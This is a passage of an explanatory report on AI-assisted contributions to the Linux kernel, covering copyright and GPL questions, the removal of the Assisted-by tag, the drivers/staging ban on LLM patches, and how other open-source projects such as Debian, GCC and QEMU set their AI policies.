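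The networking subsystem already has an organisation, the netdev foundation, that could make the funding less dependent on one company. The foundation has sponsors and a technical committee of nine developers, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, LPC (2025). By February 2026 its machines were running the subsystem's automatic tests, although a memory-chip shortage had delayed delivery of more machines. If Meta and other companies paid into a shared LLM budget there, the committee could choose the models and publish what they cost, and Kicinski wouldn't have to rely on his employer's goodwill.

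## Does losing the tag weaken the kernel's copyright or licence?

No stage of a Sashiko review checks for code a model copied from someone else's program. If Ida Holm's coding assistant reproduced a function from another company's driver, the review might find every bug in it and still miss the copyright problem. Linux would then contain code that its developers had no right to distribute.

The code may also have no owner. The kernel's licence, GPL-2.0, lets people use and change Linux, but anyone who distributes it must offer the source code under the same terms. The licence can be enforced because the authors hold copyright, so other people need their permission to copy the code. If Claude wrote Holm's driver and US law gives nobody copyright in it, a company could put that driver into a closed product without asking anyone.

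Some kernel developers had hoped the tag would help with copied code. After the Prague summit, the blog LPAR made a separate and much bigger claim, that removing the tag would leave the kernel without an enforceable licence.

### Code that belongs to somebody else

The SCO Group sued IBM in 2003, alleging that IBM had put code from Unix, an older operating system, into Linux. The kernel project responded by introducing the DCO in 2004, and the dispute lasted for years. In August 2025 Corbet wrote that accepting LLM-generated code could lead to a similar lawsuit if somebody turned out to have a copyright claim on it.

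Ellie (2026) raised the same concern in *Linux Firmware AI Agents and Unlicensed Snippets*, sent to the kernel mailing list on 10 June as a follow-up to a message from May. Ellie had heard that kernel developers used LLMs mainly to backport patches (adapt them to older kernels), which would make copying unlikely. But the kernel's rules also allowed entirely new AI-written code, and Ellie cited research suggesting that models sometimes copy without being asked to. To Ellie, the kernel therefore seemed to be "ingesting snippets from unknown sources of unknown licensing at an increasing rate". The message didn't identify any copied code in Linux, and nobody seems to have replied.

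The first major ruling by a US appeals court on AI coding tools and open-source code came on 16 September. Programmers had sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, whose models were trained on public code from GitHub. Their complaint included cases in which Copilot produced "essentially verbatim" copies of their work without the licence terms or the authors' names. They relied on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing such information. Miller (2026), writing for the court in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, rejected the claim because Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, so it doesn't remove anything.

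Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (the headline names the wrong court), quotes Karen Sandler, who heads the Software Freedom Conservancy, warning that it is "very easy to overread this decision". She pointed out that, according to the decision itself, generating code may still infringe copyright. CCIA, a trade group that had filed a brief on GitHub's side, concedes the same point in *Doe v. Github* (2026). The judges didn't decide whether the companies could legally train on the code, and a claim that the companies broke the open-source licences was still before the district court in September.

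So the ruling doesn't protect Holm if her driver contains somebody else's code. The owner could still bring a copyright claim, and under US law a person can infringe without knowing it.

The risk is much smaller for most kernel patches than for a new driver. Copyright protects how a program is written, not the facts and methods behind it. Levin's hash-table patch replaced 128 with 7, and there is hardly another way to write that. A driver several hundred lines long could contain more copied code, though the model may have learned most of the driver from other Linux drivers, which already have a suitable licence.

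It could also have learned from a project under version 3 of the GPL, whose code can't go into a GPL-2.0-only kernel. Code under a more permissive licence can go in, but only with its notices. Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that nearly every open-source licence requires people to keep the copyright notice and attribution. The programmers said Copilot left these out.

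US courts have many chances to change this. An appeals court ruled against a defunct legal-research start-up in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database, but specified that the case did not involve generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect other AI suits to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright suits that month.

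### Finding the commits after a ruling

Corbet recalled on 1 July that the tag was partly meant to let developers look up commits that "might have been tainted by" a particular LLM if a copyright ruling put that LLM "in a bad position".

Suppose a court rules against a model that contributors used for a quarter of their AI-assisted patches. In the earlier example of 1,000 patches, 500 had AI help and 100 carried the tag, so this model helped with 125. If its users added the tag as often as other contributors did, 25 of those 125 patches carry it.

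| What git records | Patches to check | Patches from this model among them | Patches from this model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tag, if everyone had used it | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Original tag, used as rarely as in 7.3 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Short tag, used as rarely as in 7.3 | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| No tag | 1,000 | 125 | 0 |

The short form, "Assisted-by: LLM", makes the list four times as long without adding any patches from the model in question. But low compliance is a bigger problem, because the list omits four in five of the model's patches whichever form contributors use. In a cycle the size of Linux 7.3, that would be about 1,850 commits. Developers who needed to find all of them would have to search everything, just as they would without a tag.

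They could do this without knowing who had used which model. A copyright owner who sues has to identify the copied work, and developers can then compare it with the kernel's source, largely by script if the copy is close. That search would also catch a function someone pasted in by hand. It doesn't work if nobody has complained yet or if the owner keeps the original code secret. In those cases, 25 labelled patches would at least be an easy place to start.

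A ruling against a model probably wouldn't affect everything it had written, either. If a court decided that a company had trained its model illegally, the company might owe a lot of money, but Holm's humidity function would still be a problem only if it closely resembled somebody's protected code. Probably far fewer than 125 patches in 1,000 resemble protected code that closely.

Removing the rule doesn't erase the tags already in git. Linux 7.0 to 7.3 have about 2,700 tagged commits in total, many of which presumably name a model. If a maintainer stripped the tag before applying a patch, the emailed version in the list archive should still have it. For later kernels, developers will have to search whatever contributors chose to write in their changelogs and cover letters.

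### What a sign-off can certify

In 2025 Levin pointed other developers to the Linux Foundation's guidance on generative AI. Under that guidance, contributors should make sure that the tool's terms don't restrict what they do with its output, and that the output contains no existing copyrighted material. Michal Hocko, another kernel developer, asked how maintainers could know whether a patch met these conditions. Levin answered that the submitter's Signed-off-by was for this purpose. Corbet saw some sense in this but doubted that it would reassure nervous maintainers, since submitters are unlikely to judge the copyright status any better than maintainers can.

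Holm can read her assistant's terms of service, but she can't check its output against all of the model's training data. If she asks Claude where a function came from, the answer may be a guess.

The DCO doesn't fit her situation very well. She can fairly say that she created the driver "in part" if she rewrote half of Claude's code, but this is doubtful if she only typed one sentence. She also promises that she has the right to submit the code, with no exception for what she can't know. The clause on earlier work requires a suitable licence only "to the best of my knowledge", but it assumes that she knows which work she built on. With AI output, she may not know that it was based on any earlier work.

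Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer, argued in a comment on Corbet's article that the project could hardly ask more of people who use an AI assistant than of those who get help from a friend or coworker. But a coworker could certify the code before Holm passed it on, whereas with Claude she has to certify all of it herself.

Holm's sign-off still gives maintainers someone to question, and it shows that they asked for an assurance before accepting the code. It has no effect on a copyright owner who never agreed to anything. If she signs in good faith but is wrong, the kernel still contains the copied function. A tag would at most have warned her maintainer, Paul Renner, that she knew less than usual about what she was certifying.

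### The "Corporate Linux" argument

*Corporate Linux*, the essay that LPAR published on 14 October, is about the kernel's own rights. Its argument has four steps:

1. In the US, nobody can hold copyright in AI-generated output.
2. To protect a work that is partly AI-generated, its author must disclose which parts those are.
3. Without a record, nobody can tell which parts of Linux an AI wrote, so nobody can claim copyright in it.
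4. The GPL therefore can't be enforced in the US, and companies there can close off Linux.

LPAR acknowledges that case law hasn't fully settled the matter. The claim about AI output is right for works a machine makes alone. Stephen Thaler tried to register an image and named his AI system as its only author. A federal judge upheld the Copyright Office's refusal in August 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright", according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. An appeals court agreed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court then declined to hear the case.

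The law is less clear when a person directs the AI and corrects its work. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. Jason Allen is challenging that view in a federal court in Colorado. According to Romano Law, he spent more than 100 hours refining prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and produced hundreds of versions of one picture. In the Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's lawyers argued that nobody can hold copyright in the image Midjourney made, and dealt separately with the changes Allen made afterwards.

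Allen's case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and the court doesn't seem to have ruled by early December. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) says another applicant, Sahni, sued the Office on 8 May.

If the Copyright Office is right, Holm has no copyright in a driver she generated from a one-sentence prompt. Lorenzo Stoakes, who reworked the "hideous" code his LLM had produced, has copyright in his changes if they were creative enough.

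The essay is wrong about disclosure because it treats registering a work and owning its copyright as the same thing. The guidance it quotes is for people applying to register a work. Copyright begins when an author writes down something original, with no application required. If Holm wrote her driver's error handling by hand and Claude wrote the rest, she can own the error handling even if she tells nobody about Claude.

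Registration does matter if she wants to sue. The owner of an American work generally has to apply and wait for the Copyright Office's decision before suing, and registering early lets the owner claim fixed damages and legal fees. Applicants have to exclude AI-generated material unless there is very little of it. The Office asked Allen to leave out what Midjourney had made and refused registration when he wouldn't, according to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*.

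But Holm, or her employer, would be the one applying for registration. She knows what she wrote by hand, or can find out if she kept her drafts, so she doesn't need the tag in git. An honest mistake on the form wouldn't necessarily invalidate the registration, because the Supreme Court held in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022) that a registration can survive errors the applicant didn't know about.

The tag would have been a poor guide for the application anyway, because the Copyright Office asks which material a person wrote and which an AI generated, and the tag never recorded that. If Holm explains in her cover letter which functions Claude wrote, as the summit suggested, she'll have a much more useful record.

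An enforcement suit also doesn't require sorting the whole kernel into human and AI parts. Contributors or their employers keep the copyright in their own work, so one developer can sue over her own code. The company she sues can't defend itself by showing that an LLM wrote other parts, because it would still be distributing hers. Most of Linux dates from before LLMs could write usable kernel code, and git records when each change went in. A company that wanted to ship Linux under its own licence terms would have to remove everything people had written, and the scattered functions left wouldn't run.

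Records of authorship can still decide a case. Christoph Hellwig sued VMware in Germany for breaking the GPL, and a Hamburg court dismissed the suit in 2016, largely because he hadn't shown precisely enough which of his protected code was in VMware's product. A future defendant could demand to know which lines an LLM wrote, and a developer without notes might struggle to answer. This is the best point in LPAR's favour, but the tag could just as easily have hurt the developer, because the defendant could have cited it as a reason to doubt that she wrote the code.

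The tag would also have helped a company looking for code to take without following the GPL, because it marked the commits most likely to contain code nobody owned. Now that the tag is gone, a company that wants to copy Holm's driver has to guess whether she wrote enough of it to sue for infringement.

LPAR quotes a sentence from LWN's summit report about companies "maintaining private kernels with LLM help" as evidence that kernel developers understood the copyright problem. The sentence doesn't mention copyright. The GPL has always allowed companies to change Linux privately if they don't distribute the result. LLMs may make that cheaper, with or without the tag.

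LPAR's worry makes more sense over a longer period. Suppose Linux starts with 40 million human-written lines and grows by 2 million a year, and half of the new lines have no copyright owner. After ten years, 10 million of its 60 million lines, about 17 percent, would have no owner. Companies still couldn't make the kernel proprietary, but they could take entire drivers, or a new subsystem that an LLM had written from scratch. Labelling that code wouldn't give anyone copyright in it. Developers who want the GPL to cover it would have to write more of it themselves.

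## Who restricts AI-written code, inside the kernel and outside it?

Beginners are expected to write their own code in drivers/staging, the kernel's tree for unfinished drivers. On 3 August 2026 its maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, announced that he would reject any LLM-generated patch for it unless the patch fixed a real security bug.

### A gym for new developers

He had been dealing with bad patches there for months. On 14 April, in *staging*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) rejected a patch that added 52,564 lines and had no commit message. He asked whether the sender really meant to make the driver so much bigger and added, "Please don't use AI to generate patches".

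On 16 July Kroah-Hartman criticised a series of 61 patches for a Wi-Fi driver. The sender admitted using an LLM to suggest changes, draft commit messages and help replace one of the driver's cryptographic functions. Kroah-Hartman replied that the documentation required an Assisted-by line for this. He also said the first patch was obviously wrong and told the sender to learn kernel development without an LLM first.

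Staging is full of easy jobs, such as fixing code layout or moving a driver to a newer interface. The Russian news report *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026) says that developers could have done these with automatic tools long ago, but leave some for people to practise on. Linux Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying that anyone who uses an LLM to clean up staging code is "EXPLICITLY defeating the whole purpose of it existing". He compared the directory to a gym. He thought LLMs were becoming reasonable tools for heavy lifting, but only for people who had trained enough to judge the result.

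The exception for security fixes is narrow because Kroah-Hartman thinks at least a third of what LLMs report as security issues is "flat out wrong or harmful". Senders must test the fix on the hardware the driver controls and describe how they tested it. They must also be ready to prove that the bug is real and can affect a user.

The hardware test probably accounts for most of the restriction's effect. If Ida Holm's sensor driver were in staging, she could test a fix on her own Frost 100. Someone who runs Claude over the whole directory might find a dozen suspected bugs, but is unlikely to own the obscure devices needed to test the fixes.

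How far the rule extends is less clear. In a short social media post, Kroah-Hartman applied it to patches that are LLM "generated or assisted", which could include Holm's translated commit message. His longer explanation covers only generated patches and code clean-ups, so he may not have meant to include translations.

He enforces the rule by spotting AI patches, which he calls "VERY obvious" when newcomers send them, and he warned people not to try to trick him. His confidence is hard to check, because he can't count the patches that fooled him. But a missed patch does less harm in staging than elsewhere, since nobody should be relying on the code there. It mainly harms the newcomer, who learned nothing. One person who replied to his post thought many senders didn't care about learning and only wanted a kernel contribution for their CVs. If so, the comparison with a gym won't persuade them,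 but having their patches rejected might.

Kroah-Hartman uses AI himself. His "clanker" branch, named after a slang insult for robots, began as an experiment with AI-assisted fuzzing (feeding a program strange inputs to make it fail). According to It's FOSS's *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux*, the tool found real bugs in the kernel's file-sharing code, and other developers now send him patches tagged the same way. His use of AI is consistent with the staging rule, which is meant for people who still need the practice.

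### Does the staging rule contradict Torvalds?

In October, while arguing about a patch to the documentation for the whole project, Torvalds called "don't use AI for X" an idiotic concept. The staging rule has that form, but there is no sign that he objected to it. It's FOSS argued that the rule fits within the kernel's existing policy, and that is right as far as the text goes, because generated-content.rst lets any maintainer reject tool-generated patches outright.

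The two men's reasons also conflict less than their words do. Torvalds argued that people can understand their code whatever tools they use, and Kroah-Hartman wants beginners to acquire that understanding in the first place. Torvalds mocked the idea of making Pinchart write assembly language, but universities make students write it, and few people think that's stupid. Students need the lesson, even though a professional can save time by skipping it.

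Torvalds also turns away unwelcome work, but for other reasons. In May he complained that people were sending trivial patches, some prompted by AI reviews, too late in the 7.1 cycle, according to Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel* (2026). He objected that the fifth release candidate was the wrong time for small clean-ups, and this objection would have applied equally to handwritten ones.

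Kroah-Hartman doesn't appear to have withdrawn the staging rule by early December. The removal of the Assisted-by tag, which he had opposed in July, weakens his position a little. In July he could tell the sender of the 61 patches that the documentation required the tag, but for later kernels he can cite only the softer request in generated-content.rst. He announced the staging rule by email, so a newcomer who reads only the documentation may not learn of it until he rejects their patch.

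### Other parts of the kernel

No other subsystem seems to have a ban like this. Written disclosure rules for single subsystems are also hard to find, although Brauner suggested in July leaving the whole matter to the subsystems. In April Nicolai Buchwitz proposed adding a passage on AI to networking's own handbook, but his patch covered the tools for reviewing code, not disclosure.

Maintainers' practices differed even while the kernel-wide rule existed. Kroah-Hartman demanded the tag, and at least one other maintainer removed it. Corbet (2026) wrote in *Documentation* that he had asked documentation contributors where their work came from, and that simple ignorance was one of the biggest reasons people broke the rules.

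Knowing that a patch is AI-written doesn't help when its sender won't answer questions about it. In March Corbet described a newcomer who had sent many machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the memory-management documentation. Reviewers asked sharp questions and got no reply. Corbet remarked that somebody who had produced that many pages would once have cared enough to defend them. His remark explains why large contributions used to be fairly good evidence of commitment and no longer are.

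Brauner already had a model for rules that don't require contributors to disclose AI use. He had persuaded the systemd project, whose software starts and manages services on most Linux systems, to treat AI like any older tool. Contributors must do the thinking and planning before they let a tool do "the grunt work", and they may not credit an AI as an author or co-author. Those who can't show that they understand their code lose the maintainers' trust, and the project may exclude them. Maiolino, another kernel developer, found these rules "very reasonable" (2026, in *coding-assistants*).

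### Debian's vote

Debian, the Linux distribution, held a vote of its developers on AI-assisted contributions. Lucas Nussbaum started the debate in February by proposing to allow them, as the archive of Debian's voting mailing list shows. By August the ballot had eight proposals and "None of the above". According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), voting ran from 15 to 28 August, and 1,045 developers were eligible to vote. At least 409 of them voted.

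Voters ranked the options, and the winner was the text that beat every other in a head-to-head comparison. The table gives each text's result against "None of the above" and against the winner, listing the votes for that text first.

| Text | Against "None of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI contributions through the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Reject LLMs as far as practical; disclosure compulsory | 176–230 | 127–272 |
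| "Debian is created by humans": no AI output in contributions | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Avoid LLMs because of the climate | 225–176 | 154–244 |
| Accept AI for Debian's own work; contributors should mark it | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Allow AI with conditions; contributors should disclose it | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| A cautious approach; disclosure voluntary | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| "Responsible Use of Generative AI"; disclosure voluntary | 281–126 | Winner |

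The winning text, by Marc Haber, neither endorses nor prohibits AI. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, as they would without AI, and must get agreement before making automated changes to many packages. Debian encourages them to disclose AI help but doesn't require it. The kernel reached a similar position six weeks later.

Matthias Geiger based his proposed ban on concerns about copyright, quality, the strain on reviewers and the conduct of AI companies, whose data collectors had made parts of Debian's website unreachable. He also argued, much as Kroah-Hartman had, that newcomers who depend on LLMs never learn enough to replace experienced developers who burn out. Because the ban would have changed Debian's founding Social Contract, it needed a three-to-one majority, but it failed to get even a simple majority. Geiger had conceded that enforcement could be difficult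 and called the text a statement of intent.

The proposal "Debian is created by humans" would have kept all AI output out of direct contributions, and a small majority in Debian's vote preferred it to no decision at all. Many of them liked Haber's text better, so the result doesn't mean that Debian's developers are comfortable with AI.

Nussbaum's text, the most relevant to the kernel, said that contributors should disclose substantial AI help and suggested an Assisted-by line as one convenient way to do so. Haber's text beat it by 203 votes to 148. The two differ in tone as well as on disclosure, so the vote wasn't only about labelling, but it shows that others shared the kernel maintainers' doubts. It is too early to tell whether the resolution has changed what people send to Debian.

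### Bans and partial bans

Gentoo, another distribution, has one of the oldest and broadest bans. Its council voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid any content made "with the assistance of" AI language tools, because of copyright, ethical and quality concerns. Read literally, this covers even a commit message translated with such a tool. Michał Górny's announcement of the ban left open how to inform contributors and described no means of detecting violations. The ban applies only to Gentoo's own work, so its users still get a Linux kernel that contains plenty of AI-assisted code. There is no sign that Gentoo has relaxed the ban.

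NetBSD, a separate operating system, nearly bans LLM-generated code. In April, It's FOSS reported that NetBSD developers class such code as "tainted" and need written approval from the project's core developers before adding any.

QEMU, a program that imitates a whole computer in software, banned AI-generated code in June 2025 because the code's licence status was unclear. QEMU's original policy allowed people to use AI for research and debugging if none of the output went into the contribution. To get an exception, a contributor had to satisfy the maintainers about the copyright and licence of the tool's output. Maintainers could reject anything they believed was AI-generated, so they didn't have to win the kind of argument Babka thought kernel maintainers would lose.

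Within a year of QEMU's ban, on 29 May 2026, Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed relaxing it. He wrote that a blanket ban had been easy to maintain while LLM output was rarely usable on its own, but that the tools had improved. His proposal would let contributors use AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes if they disclosed it, according to Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions*. It's unclear whether QEMU adopted the change.

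GCC, a compiler that many people use to build Linux, chose a similar compromise. Its steering committee announced a policy on 29 July, three months after setting up a working group because contributors wanted to know whether they could use AI. Under GCC's *AI Policy*, maintainers decline any "legally significant" contribution with LLM-generated content. lechynte.srht.site's *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) explains that this means roughly 15 lines or more, the point at which the GNU project thinks copyright starts to matter. Maintainers may accept smaller changes, and test cases of any length.

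Anyone who contributes LLM-generated content to GCC must put an Assisted-by tag, which Linux has dropped, in the commit message. The tag may work better in GCC because contributors have a clear definition of what to label, and because most large AI contributions are forbidden, so the tag only has to cover tests and small fixes. But the size limit also gives people a reason to hide AI help with anything longer. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

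Suppose Holm has an LLM write an eight-line bug fix, a test and a 300-line feature. These projects would treat her work very differently:

| Project | Eight-line fix | Test | 300-line feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, outside drivers/staging | Allowed, disclosure requested | Allowed, disclosure requested | Allowed, disclosure requested |
| Linux, drivers/staging | Refused, unless it is a security fix tested on the hardware | Refused | Refused |
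| Debian | Allowed, disclosure voluntary | Allowed, disclosure voluntary | Allowed, disclosure voluntary |
| Kubernetes | Allowed with disclosure, but no Assisted-by line | Allowed with disclosure, but no Assisted-by line | Allowed with disclosure, but no Assisted-by line |
| GCC | Allowed at the maintainer's discretion, with the tag | Allowed at the maintainer's discretion, with the tag | Refused |
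| QEMU, original ban | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| QEMU, Bonzini's proposal | Allowed with disclosure | Allowed with disclosure | Probably refused |
| NetBSD | Needs written approval | Needs written approval | Needs written approval |
| Gentoo | Refused | Refused | Refused |

GCC would almost certainly have declined Torvalds's page-cache patches, however openly he described Claude's part in them.

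### Do most open-source projects ban AI code?

The best available count of AI policies in open source comes from Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. They searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 policies. Of these, 83.3 percent permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9 percent forbade it. This contradicts the October report on the tag by Hackaday's Posch, in which she wrote that "most open source projects have firmly banished or heavily curtailed" contributions made with LLMs.

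Most projects have no policy. The researchers found rules in only 245 of the 2,000 repositories, about one in eight. The 14.9 percent is about 42 bans, or roughly 2 percent of all the repositories. They will have missed some, because they searched for certain words in certain files and wouldn't have found a rule announced by email, like Kroah-Hartman's. But Posch would be right about "most" only if they had missed about a thousand bans.

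"Heavily curtailed" is vaguer. About two-thirds of the policies require a person to review, understand or test the work. If that counts as heavy curtailment, Linux also heavily curtails AI-written code, though Posch presented it as taking the "exact opposite approach".

Posch's impression is still understandable. Gentoo, NetBSD, QEMU and GCC are old and important projects, and their bans made news, whereas a web framework that quietly allows AI with a few conditions did not. (Zacchiroli had publicly supported Nussbaum's proposal at Debian, so he had a side in the argument. On a sample of 30 policies, though, two of the authors classified the texts separately and agreed 90 percent of the time.)

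The share of permissive policies may be growing. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), an earlier study of 1,000 repositories, found that 78 percent of 118 policies allowed AI. The later sample was larger and included hand-picked projects, so the five-point difference is weak evidence of growth. Half of the 92 dedicated policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked had been revised at least once, often to tighten quality controls or clarify disclosure.

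Permissive projects also defend themselves against slop. The researchers found 188 countermeasures in the policies, and nearly half involved closing bad submissions quickly. About a fifth were bans on users, and 14 percent were bans on fully autonomous agents. LLVM, another compiler project, gives its maintainers a standard reply to paste under contributions that break its rules. These written threats and procedures don't show how many contributions anyone has refused, or whether the rules led to better ones.

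### Disclosure in other projects

Nearly half of the policies (48.8 percent) require contributors to disclose AI use. Pull request descriptions, GitHub's nearest equivalent to a cover letter, make up 65 percent of the places named for disclosure, and commit messages make up 27 percent. The Prague summit's decision to move disclosure out of the commit message matches the more common practice.

Few commits elsewhere carry an AI label either. According to *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), 2.93 percent of nearly 590,000 commits in 5,682 heavily used repositories had an explicit sign of AI involvement in the year to 29 July 2026. The monthly share rose from 0.48 percent in August 2025 to 5.32 percent in July 2026. These figures are minimums because they exclude disclosures made only in pull requests.

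The July figure is almost the same as the 5 percent that Corbet found in Linux 7.2-rc1 a few weeks earlier. The comparison is rough, because some coding agents credit themselves automatically, which raises the figure in projects that allow it. But the kernel had told contributors to add a tag, while most popular projects had no AI policy. If those projects reached similar rates, the kernel's rule may have affected disclosure less than either its supporters or its critics assumed.
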